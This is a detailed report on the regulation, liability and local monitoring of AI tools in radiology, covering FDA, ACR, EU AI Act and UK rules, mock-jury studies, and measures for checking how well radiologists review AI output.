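Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as medical devices or how much evidence each level of risk would require. The law firm expects formal guidance to take months or years. The FDA also asks in the paper whether it could accept more uncertainty before a device is sold in return for strong monitoring afterwards. It refused Harrison.ai a similar exchange in April, but here it is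 only asking for opinions. Comments closed on 19 October. The FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* web page states that the paper is not draft or final guidance.

Many drafting products use a general model from another company. In the paper, the FDA holds that the device manufacturer must evaluate the finished product, whoever built the model inside it. The agency proposes letting model developers voluntarily file technical information that device manufacturers can refer to. It proposes no separate rules for AI agents but asks whether they need extra oversight.

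### What the American College of Radiology expects

Professional guidance covers radiologists' own duties more fully than device law does. The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* reports that in 2026 the College's council approved a document on AI developed with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine.

The American College of Radiology's *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)* recommends that only "qualified end-users" rely on AI output. These are licensed practitioners who can interpret the images without the software and judge whether its output is valid. The College advises against communicating or permanently storing AI results until such a person has incorporated them into the usual reporting process. Two practices would not meet this standard: sending a preliminary result straight to the referring doctor,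 and sending an automatic alert that a treatment team acts on before a qualified reader has looked.

A practice may use a triage tool for diagnosis only if it has made an informed decision to go beyond the tool's intended purpose. It should also consider whether radiologists will report the AI's result and any disagreement with it. Some states may require this reporting by law.

The American College of Radiology places responsibility and liability for care on both the practice and its physicians. In *ACR Response to OSTP RFI on AI Regulatory Reforms*, a submission to the White House science office, the College extends the user's responsibility to hypothetical autonomous systems and says hospitals should deploy them only under the oversight of qualified users. It is not obvious how a radiologist could take responsibility for an exam that no one opened, except by answering for the decision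 to use the software.

The practice parameter excludes AI that works only inside the scanner, such as CT reconstruction and MRI acceleration. This is the placement where the radiologist has the least chance of noticing an error.

A court may consider the document even though it is not meant to set a legal standard of care. Its preamble cites two US cases about earlier College standards. In *Iowa Medical Society v. Iowa Board of Nursing* (2013), the Iowa Supreme Court declined to treat a College standard on fluoroscopy (live X-ray imaging) as a national rule on who may perform it. In *Stanley v. McCarver* (2003), a concurring opinion in an Arizona appeals court called professional standards useful for determining what a doctor owes a patient. A patient's lawyer could likewise use the AI document to argue, for example, that a hospital should have trained its radiologists or monitored the software.

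### Human oversight under the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act places duties on the company that provides an AI system and on the "deployer", the organisation that uses it, which for radiology software is usually the hospital. The Act covers companies that sell AI systems in the EU wherever they are based, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

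Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Under the article, they should also remain aware of automation bias.

Article 26 requires the hospital to assign this oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The hospital must also follow the instructions for use, monitor the system and suspend its use if it appears to present a risk. The hospital must keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

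These duties are easiest to meet for a mark on an image, which the radiologist can check and, if it is wrong, ignore. They are harder to meet for a triage flag, because the radiologist can reorder the worklist but would need to know which unflagged patients are ill to do so usefully. Article 14 does not explicitly require a person to review each medical result, so a provider might argue that a hospital can oversee rule-out software by monitoring it and stopping it when necessary. That could limit later errors, but it would not help a patient whose exam the software had already wrongly cleared.

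#### How the Act meets medical device law

An AI medical device is high-risk under the EU AI Act if device law requires an outside body to assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that this applies to most diagnostic imaging software. Industry groups wanted medical device law alone to cover such products, and the European Parliament proposed a change in that direction, but EU legislators did not adopt it. Manufacturers must therefore satisfy both laws, although the European Commission can limit overlapping requirements.

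The choice matters more for hospitals than for manufacturers. According to Team-NB, an association of the bodies that assess devices, developers would have faced the same requirements either way, because the proposed change would have moved the AI Act's requirements into device law. Team-NB also expects one combined assessment to cover both laws. But *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), from the campaign group Health Action International, argues that device law focuses on manufacturers and places no comparable duties on hospitals, so without the AI Act hospitals would lack clear requirements to monitor AI and train staff. Hospitals would still owe their patients reasonable care under national law, but that law usually applies after harm has occurred.

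The question may return because a separate Commission proposal from December 2025 would make device law the main framework and apply the AI Act to medical devices only to a limited extent.

#### When the duties apply

The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* postponed the duties for high-risk systems. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, confirms that the date for AI in medical devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. A hospital that uses such software today therefore does not yet have to meet Article 26 of the AI Act.

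Some software may stay outside the rules for longer. COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that systems already on the market in August 2028 will be covered only if their design later changes substantially, a term the law does not define. The Act as adopted in 2024 also gave public authorities, which could include many public hospitals, until August 2030 to make older systems comply. A radiologist might therefore use two similar tools but have a legal right to proper training and support for only one of them.

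The amended law also exempts functions that only optimise performance or control quality, unless their failure would endanger health. A scanner manufacturer might claim this exemption for noise removal, but the claim should fail if the software can erase a small lesion.

### Who may report an exam in the United Kingdom

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates AI software as a medical device in the UK. Separate rules govern who may report an exam. For X-rays and CT in Great Britain, the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017 require the employer to ensure that someone with adequate training and the employer's authorisation records a clinical evaluation of each exposure. This person need not be a radiologist, and trained radiographers reported many of the X-rays in LungIMPACT.

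The regulations assign these tasks to people, so a hospital that let software issue the only report would struggle to show who had evaluated the exposure. The regulations do not cover MRI or ultrasound, which use no ionising radiation. For those scans, the limits come from device law, professional standards and the hospital's duty of care.

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the NHS on which technologies to use, called in 2023 for more research before the NHS adopted AI for chest X-rays of patients referred by their GPs with suspected lung cancer. In January 2025, it allowed four fracture-detection products in urgent care while hospitals gathered more evidence. In both assessments, the software assisted a health professional who also looked at the image. The Royal College of Radiologists also supports AI as an aid, but its response to the EDITH trial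 showed that it does not see AI as a quick solution to the shortage of radiologists.

A patient harmed by a negligent report in an NHS hospital normally claims against the trust rather than the radiologist. The radiologist may still have to answer to the General Medical Council, which can restrict or remove a doctor's right to practise.

### Mock juries and the radiologist who overrules AI

In a malpractice case, the patient generally has to show that the doctor's care fell below the expected standard and that this caused the harm. If the software flagged a tumour that the radiologist dismissed, the patient's lawyer can present the stored flag as evidence that the tumour was visible.

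Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and colleagues tested how much such a flag might influence jurors. They asked more than 1,300 people to consider lawsuits against a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer (Brown University, *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds*, 2025). All the participants were eligible for jury duty in the United States (Xi and Shroff, *Juror perception of radiologist liability can be affected by artificial intelligence*, 2025). The researchers varied whether the radiologist had used AI and whether the AI had found the abnormality.

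The radiologist missed the abnormality in every version of each case, but more participants held the radiologist liable when the AI had flagged it. For the brain bleed, the share was 72.9% when the AI had flagged it and 50.0% when the AI had missed it too. For the lung cancer, the shares were 78.7% and 63.5%. AZmed, which sells radiology AI, reports these figures in its post *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*.

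AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that participants judged the radiologist less harshly when they knew the AI's error rates. When the researchers disclosed that half of the AI's flags were false, the share who held the radiologist liable for missing the brain bleed fell from 72.9% to 48.8%.

If a department knows its AI tool's rate of false flags, that could help a radiologist's defence, because the rate helps explain why a reasonable radiologist might doubt a flag. It does not show whether this radiologist looked carefully before dismissing the flag.

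#### Reading the scan twice

*Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports a second experiment, by members of the same team, on whether the order of reading matters. The 282 participants read about a 50-year-old patient with a suspected stroke. In the case, as described in AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), AI flagged a brain bleed on the CT, but the radiologist missed it. Doctors then gave a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused permanent injury.

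Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* describes a study in which participants judged a malpractice case against a radiologist who used AI. One group was told that the radiologist read the scan only after the AI had flagged it. The other was told that the radiologist read it once before seeing the AI's result and again afterwards. The second group sided with the patient less often.

This gives radiologists a reason to favour an unaided first reading, but it is not evidence that patients are safer. In the story, the radiologist missed the bleed both times, and the patient suffered the same injury. In Pesapane's experiment, deciding first did little to protect radiologists from wrong advice. A department could choose a workflow because it looks careful in court, even though the second look makes other patients wait longer.

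#### Following advice that turns out to be wrong

In an older experiment, described in *Artificial Intelligence Viewed Favorably by Juries, Research Suggests*, participants judged a doctor choosing a chemotherapy dose with advice from AI. They viewed the doctor more favourably for accepting the advice, especially when it recommended standard care, even if the decision was wrong and harmed the patient.

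Jurors may judge radiology cases differently from drug-dose cases, because a radiologist who accepts a false mark can be confronted with the image. But if they react similarly, agreeing with the AI would be legally safer than overruling it, and radiologists might order follow-up tests for flags they believe are false. In the example with 2% prevalence, the tool raised 99 false flags per 1,000 scans. If radiologists acted on one in ten of these to protect themselves, about 10 patients would have unnecessary tests or treatment for every 18 whose clots the tool correctly flagged.

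The same reactions could also make an unflagged exam feel safer than it is. Participants were more forgiving of a radiologist who missed disease when the AI had missed it too, and readers already tend to overlook disease that the AI leaves unmarked.

None of these percentages predicts the result of a real trial. Participants responded to short written cases, and Alexander Stremitzer, who worked on the chemotherapy experiment, points out that liability also depends on expert testimony and on how jurors interact. In England, a judge decides almost all medical negligence claims without a jury. Attitudes may also change as AI becomes more familiar. Bernstein says in Penn State's *How AI-integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that people's perception of AI is "evolving quickly along with the technology".

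### Is a signature enough to make the radiologist responsible?

A radiologist who signs a report vouches for all of it, including any sentences that software wrote. The strongest reason for this rule is that it gives the patient and the referring doctor one identifiable person who has examined the images and can correct the report. It also discourages radiologists from blaming the software for errors they could have caught.

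But requiring a signature doesn't give the radiologist time to check the report. Suppose a department schedules 240 exams with AI drafts for an eight-hour shift, or two minutes each. If a proper check takes three minutes, the radiologist can check only 160 of them and would have to sign the other 80 with little or no review. The radiologist could slow down or refuse to sign, but 80 patients would then wait longer, and the department might expect the backlog to be cleared by the next day.

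Holding only the radiologist liable would give the hospital little reason to change the schedule. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for a system they barely control.

One reply is to hold the hospital responsible for the conditions in which radiologists work, since it chose the software, set the workload and decided whether anyone would follow up disagreements between the AI and the report. The College's practice parameter already names the practice alongside its physicians. Article 26 will strengthen this argument in the EU, because a hospital that assigns oversight to someone with no time to do it has arguably not provided the support the article requires.

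Another option is to make the manufacturer pay for errors that its product causes. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. A patient will generally have to prove that the software was defective and caused the harm, but not that the company was careless. Proving a defect may be difficult, because a tool with 90% sensitivity misses one diseased patient in ten even when it works as described. The company can also argue that it instructed the radiologist to interpret every image independently. In its answer to Harrison.ai, the FDA recognised that a radiologist may be unable to tell that the software is wrong, which weakens that defence in principle.

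Courts could also divide responsibility according to who was able to prevent the error. The table shows how that would work for the main placements, based on fairness rather than current law.

| Where the AI acts | What the radiologist could fairly answer for | What others could fairly answer for |
|---|---|---|
| Image reconstruction | Missing a lesion that is visible on the finished image | The manufacturer and the department, for a lesion that the software or a reduced dose removed |
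| Triage | Missing disease after opening the exam | The department, for long delays to unflagged exams |
| Marks on the image | Accepting an obviously false mark, or searching only the marked areas | The manufacturer, for errors beyond the stated performance |
| Draft report | Signing a statement that the images plainly contradict | The department, for a workload that prevents checking |
| Rule-out without a human reader | Nothing about the individual exam | The hospital, for its choice of threshold, and the manufacturer, for defects |

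To divide responsibility this way, a court would need to know what the radiologist saw, when they saw it and how long they had. A signed report doesn't record this, so the hospital would have to keep the AI's original output, the software version, the unedited draft and the times when the radiologist opened and signed the exam. These records could show that the radiologist ignored a clear warning, or that the department allowed 40 seconds for a scan that takes ten minutes to read.

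## How can a department tell whether review is working?

Timestamps, drafts and stored AI outputs might help a court divide responsibility, and they can also help a department find weak review before it harms anyone. Most monitoring covers only the software, but the department has to measure how often the software is wrong and, separately, how often the radiologist notices.

### Shadow mode and the Greater Manchester case

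A department should begin by writing down what the software may change. A triage tool might be allowed to move a chest X-ray up the worklist but not to alert a ward or remove an exam. The department then knows what to measure, which for triage includes how long unflagged exams wait. The American College of Radiology also advises practices to agree on acceptable performance before they test a tool on local data. Otherwise, a team that has spent months on a product may be tempted to accept whatever result it gets.

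The next step is to run the software in shadow mode, with its output hidden from clinicians. The department can then see how many exams the software flags and how well it works with images from local scanners, at no risk to patients. Because radiologists never see the output, the department can't learn how they respond to it.

Seven hospital trusts in Greater Manchester used shadow mode to set up a triage tool (Bramley, Sharman and colleagues, 2026, *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*). The software reports up to 124 findings on a chest X-ray, but "cancer" is not one of them, so the trusts had to choose which findings would move an X-ray up the list.

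The team compared two groups of X-rays. One came from 1,282 patients with confirmed lung cancer whose original report had described an abnormality that needed follow-up. The other was 13,802 consecutive X-rays requested by general practitioners in June and July 2024, which the software analysed in shadow mode. For each finding, the team divided its frequency in the cancer group by its frequency in the referral group. A solitary lung mass had a high ratio, as expected, but so did arthritis of the spine, because the cancer patients were on average 12 years older. Chest radiologists, reporting radiographers and respiratory physicians therefore reviewed the list of findings.

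| Findings that give an X-ray priority | Sensitivity | Estimated specificity | Referral X-rays prioritised | Cancers not prioritised (of an assumed 138) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The 18 with a ratio above 5 | 90.8% | 90.0% | 10.8% | 13 |
| 32 chosen by clinicians | 95.9% | 79.1% | 21.6% | 6 |
| All 41 of clinical significance | 97.3% | 62.7% | 37.9% | 4 |

The trusts chose the 32 findings. Compared with the list of 18, this prioritises about 7 more cancers and 1,490 more X-rays without cancer. Using all 41 would have added only 2 more cancers and another 2,245 X-rays without cancer. On the busy list from the queueing example, patients with unflagged X-rays would wait 12% longer with 18 findings, 26% longer with 32 and 55% longer with 41.

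Nobody checked which of the 13,802 referral patients had cancer. The team assumed that 1% did, or 138, and that the software would flag 95.9% of them, or 132. It had flagged 2,987 X-rays, so the other 2,855 flags counted as false:

specificity = 1 − 2,855 ÷ 13,664 = 79.1%

Assuming a prevalence of 0.5% or 2% instead would change the specificity by less than one percentage point. The sensitivity figure is more doubtful because it leaves out cancers that the original report had missed, which are probably the hardest to see. The team also tested the clinicians' choice of findings on the same X-rays the clinicians had used to make it, so Bramley and colleagues call the result calibration rather than validation. Two of the researchers worked for the suppliers of the software and its platform.

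The results went into the safety case that the trusts prepared before switching on the tool. Another hospital could not simply copy the list of 32, because its patients and scanners may differ. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that each institution validate a tool on its own data and adjust the threshold where the product and the law allow.

### Going live with limits

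At the Mayo Clinic, Cook and colleagues first release a tool to a limited group to check that the right images reach it and results arrive in time. Volunteer radiologists then test it in their normal work. The team releases it fully only after that test, usually at one site first. The volunteer stage is the department's first chance to see whether people catch the tool's errors. For a triage tool, the limits a department sets should include a maximum waiting time for unflagged exams.

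NHS England's chest AI programme, which covers 66 trusts, required staff to finish their own assessment before opening the AI's, according to Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. One site's imaging system could not restrict the AI's output to trained staff, so the site kept a training log instead. It recognised that a log would be much harder to manage in an emergency department, where more people open the images and the staff change often.

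A reading-order rule is easy to break when the list is long. A department can check compliance by comparing when each reader opened the AI result with when they recorded their own reading.

### What each measure of review shows

Every common measure of review can look good for a bad reason.

| Measure | Reassuring result | What it may mean | What else could produce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time from opening to signing | Long enough for a full search | Radiologists search the images | The exam sat open during a phone call |
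| Edit rate (share of drafts changed) | Low | The drafts are good | Radiologists sign without checking |
| Override rate (share of AI results rejected) | Low | The software is usually right | Radiologists defer to it |
| Discordance rate (share of exams where AI and report disagree) | Low | Both are accurate | The radiologist copies the AI, or both miss the same disease |
| Errors found by blinded re-reading | Few | Signed reports are accurate | The sample contained little disease |
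| Planted errors caught | Most | Radiologists notice mistakes | The planted errors were obvious |

Signing time is most useful for finding reviews that cannot have happened. A radiologist who signs a chest CT 20 seconds after opening it has not searched both lungs. Turnaround time is no substitute, because most of it is waiting. In June 2026 the British government promoted chest X-ray AI with early data showing that analysis took an average of four days, compared with eight "for the most complex cases previously" (Department of Health and Social Care's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* (2026)). These figures compare an average with the hardest cases, and they do not measure how carefully anyone looked at the X-rays.

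#### Edits and overrides

A department can't interpret a low edit rate without also knowing how many errors remain in the signed reports. Suppose radiologists in two departments each correct a serious error in 10 of every 1,000 drafts. Experts then re-read the signed reports and find 2 remaining errors per 1,000 in one department and 30 in the other. Radiologists caught 10 of 12 errors (83%) in the first department and 10 of 40 (25%) in the second, although both departments had the same edit rate.

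Override rates can also mislead because clinicians choose which AI results to respond to. Kadoury, Hussin and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons learned from deploying imaging AI with the open PACS-AI platform*, report that 78.1% of clinicians' ratings of AI results at the Montreal Heart Institute were positive. But clinicians rated only 14.9% of the reports, and they looked more often at flagged and discordant cases. Depending on how they would have rated the rest, the approval rate across all reports could be anywhere from 12% to 97%.

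Trends in acceptance rates are also hard to interpret. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, asked eight readers at two NHS trusts to accept or reject AI results on chest X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At one trust, where the readers were experienced radiographers with time set aside, acceptance stayed at about 72%. At the other, where trainee radiologists fitted the sessions around clinical work, it rose from about 71% in the first session to 83% in the tenth, according to the study's statistical model. As in the study of lung clot alerts, the rise could reflect learning or automation bias. Luis and colleagues could not tell which because they did not know the correct answers.

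Readers may also accept a flag they do not believe. *Implementing AI innovation in radiology departments in the English NHS* (Stavropoulou, Scarbrough and colleagues, 2026) found that radiographers tended to go along with the AI's flags even when they suspected a false positive, because they would be accountable for a miss. Where this happens, a low override rate partly reflects fear of blame rather than agreement with the AI.

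#### Disagreement between the AI and the report

Suppose a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity analyses 1,000 scans, of which 150 show a clot. It misses 15 clots and raises 85 false alarms. A radiologist who read every scan correctly would disagree with it on those 100 scans, a discordance rate of 10%, while one who copied every AI result would have a rate of zero. A department that rewarded low discordance would therefore favour the radiologist who copied the AI over the one who made no errors.

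Discordance is more useful as a list of exams to check than as a score. The department should expect most checks to find nothing. *A real-world evaluation of the diagnostic accuracy of radiologists* ran AI over chest exams that radiologists had already reported, and its design allowed for up to four false leads for every finding that belonged in the report.

#### Blinded re-reading and planted errors

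In blinded re-reading, an expert reads a sample of exams without seeing the original report or the AI's output. *RAISE* (2023), a framework for radiology AI safety, calls blinded expert validation on recent exams the gold standard for measuring how far performance has declined. The sample has to include exams on which the AI and the report agreed, because any disease that both missed will be in those exams.

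A department can also plant errors, as Acosta and colleagues did in draft reports, and count how many its radiologists correct. It must keep the planted exams out of real patients' records. Radiologists who recognise these exams will try harder than usual. A few cases give only a rough estimate of one person's catch rate. A radiologist who catches 8 of 10 planted errors could have a true rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%. Pooling results across the department gives a more reliable estimate and makes the exercise feel less like a trap.

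### How many exams does it take?

To estimate sensitivity, a department needs enough exams that really show the disease. The usual formula for a 95% confidence interval gives:

positive exams needed = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) ÷ margin²

To measure a sensitivity of about 90% with a margin of 5 percentage points, the department needs 3.84 × 0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 0.05², or 139 positive exams. Dividing by the prevalence gives the total number of exams needed. If 15% of exams show the disease, as with scans for suspected lung clots, the total is about 930. If 1% do, it is 13,900.

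In Greater Manchester, seven trusts took two months to collect 13,802 X-rays, which would contain about 138 detectable cancers. One average trust would need more than a year to collect as many. Cancers accumulate even more slowly in breast screening. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening* notes that 10,000 exams yield only about 50 cancers at a prevalence of 0.5%, enough to estimate a sensitivity of 90% to within about 8 percentage points.

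Someone must also find the positive exams, including those the software did not flag. A department that checks only flagged exams will never find the cases the software missed, so the software will appear to have perfect sensitivity. The Manchester team avoided re-reading thousands of X-rays by taking known cancers from a registry.

Detecting a decline takes far more exams than measuring sensitivity once. With 139 positive exams before a software update and 139 after it, a fall from 90% to 85% would usually be lost in the noise. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the department would need about 680 positive exams in each period:

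| Fall in sensitivity | Positive exams in each period | Total exams in each period, 15% prevalence | Total exams in each period, 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% to 85% | 680 | 4,500 | 68,000 |
| 90% to 70% | 60 | 400 | 6,000 |

A department can therefore hope to notice a collapse within weeks or months. But at 1% prevalence, even all seven Manchester trusts together would need about ten months of X-rays after an update to confirm a five-point fall. The supplier may have updated the software again by then.

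The same arithmetic applies to the radiologists. If they catch about 80% of serious errors in drafts, a department needs about 62 drafts with such an error to estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points. If 1% of drafts have one, experts would have to check about 6,200 drafts to find that many. The department can reduce the number to 62 by planting the errors itself.

### Earlier signs of drift

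Performance drift is a change in a tool's accuracy over time. Accuracy is slow to measure, so departments also watch for changes they can see without knowing which patients have the disease.

The simplest measure is the number of exams the tool analyses. Weekly run counts showed that the two Mayo tools had silently stopped receiving images, but a drop of a tenth in the count may not stand out from normal variation.

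The next is the share of exams that the tool flags. Luis and colleagues tracked this with a cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which adds up small departures from the expected rate until they are too large to be chance. For each exam, the chart uses the probability *p* that the tool would normally flag a patient of that age and sex. To detect a doubling of the odds, it adds:

- ln[2 ÷ (1 + *p*)] if the tool flags the exam
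- ln[1 ÷ (1 + *p*)] if it does not

With *p* at 10%, each flag adds 0.60 to the total and each unflagged exam subtracts 0.10. At the normal rate, the subtractions outweigh the additions and the total stays near its minimum of zero. If the odds of a flag double, the total climbs until it crosses a limit and triggers an alarm.

The charts in this study raised alarms for four findings across two products, although neither supplier had changed its software. The team ran many charts, each with about a 5% chance of a false alarm, so some of the four may have been false alarms. The study was a simulation on past X-rays, and several of the researchers worked for the company that makes the monitoring platform. At the second trust, the platform deleted the raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it. A department that needed to investigate a misdiagnosis months later would also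 find the data gone.

A tool's flag rate can stay steady while its accuracy falls, because the tool could miss more disease and raise more false alarms at the same time. The images can also change without making the tool less accurate. *Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) found that a high drift score was a sensitive but not a specific sign of changed performance, and accuracy for some findings improved. A department can use these signals to decide when to re-read exams, but not to predict what it will find.

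### What the registries measure

Hospitals can address the shortage of positive exams by pooling their data. In November 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a registry that compares AI results with radiology reports. The ACR says it covers tools for lung clots, brain haemorrhage, pneumothorax and about ten other uses. Fees range from $1,500 to $12,500, depending on the number of radiologists and sites.

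A participating hospital submits the AI result, scan and patient details, and the de-identified report text. A language model then reads the report and answers a question such as whether the radiologist described a haemorrhage. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* call the answer "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has annotated it. Every month the hospital can see how often its AI results match its reports, alongside the national rate and its 95% confidence interval (ACR's *Assess-AI Report User Guide* (2025)). Staff can then use the hospital's own systems to trace the exams where the two differ.

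The language model can misread a report. *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (2025) used such models to assess a haemorrhage triage tool from 29,766 head CT reports, and the best AUC was 0.78. More seriously, the registry treats the radiologist's report as the correct answer, so if radiologists start to copy the AI, agreement rises and the tool appears to improve. Comparison with the national benchmark won't reveal this if radiologists elsewhere are doing the same. A hospital can use Assess-AI to find out whether its tool behaves differently from the same tool elsewhere, which is valuable after a scanner change, but not to establish that review works.

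The UK's Royal College of Radiologists also runs a registry, but it is voluntary and records where hospitals use AI, not how well the AI performs (Chow, Lee and Wu, 2025, *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology*).

### When to stop or roll back

A department should decide in advance what would make it stop using a tool, because it will be reluctant to switch the tool off once staff rely on it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), which concerns software that judges the output of other clinical AI, proposes three triggers for a review: crossing a statistical limit, the return of a known failure, or a report of serious harm. On the Montreal platform, a model that breaches its limits goes back to silent mode for retesting, and the hospital rolls it back if the problem remains.

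Someone also needs the authority to restrict or suspend the software. In *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a team of senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers has that authority. If the team can only advise, the software may stay in use while managers discuss the backlog.

Switching off an AI tool has its own risks, so the department should test the fallback first. When Mayo's artery-outlining tool failed, specialists had to draw the outlines from scratch, and the median turnaround rose from 19 minutes to 44. Staff can manage at once without a triage tool, because the list just returns to its old order, but switching off rule-out software requires the backup readers described earlier.

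### What staff in English hospitals said

Stavropoulou and colleagues conducted 34 interviews with staff at the five hospital sites of the LungIMPACT trial. Most saw the AI as a second pair of eyes that could catch what a distracted reader missed. They also complained that it overcalled abnormalities, and one consultant radiographer expected more CT referrals because staff were "erring on the side of caution". At a site that already offered same-day CT, staff saw little to gain. A radiologist elsewhere compared faster X-ray reporting to squeezing a balloon, because each same-day CT scan delayed someone else's.

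Time was the main obstacle in the national programme. NHS England had expected hospitals to start using the tools in December 2023, but only 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024 and 43 by June 2025. Ramsay and colleagues found that clinicians with heavy workloads struggled to attend training and planning, and that sites with a dedicated project manager progressed more easily. Seven of the ten networks of trusts they studied had difficulty supplying the data the programme required to evaluate the AI, often because it was in separate systems that staff had to link by hand.

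The same shortage limits monitoring. Chow and colleagues interviewed 16 radiologists in Europe and the United States, who most often monitored AI by manually comparing its past results with radiology reports. They named a lack of time and resources among the biggest barriers to monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a survey in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI of any kind after introducing it.

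None of these studies measured burnout or how long a radiologist needs to check each AI result. The time needed for an audit is easier to estimate. At ten minutes a scan, re-reading 930 CT scans for lung clots would take 155 hours, about four weeks of one radiologist's time. At two minutes each, 13,900 chest X-rays would take 463 hours. If a department does not schedule those hours, they will have to come out of routine reading time, which leaves less time per exam and weakens the review that the audit is meant to measure.
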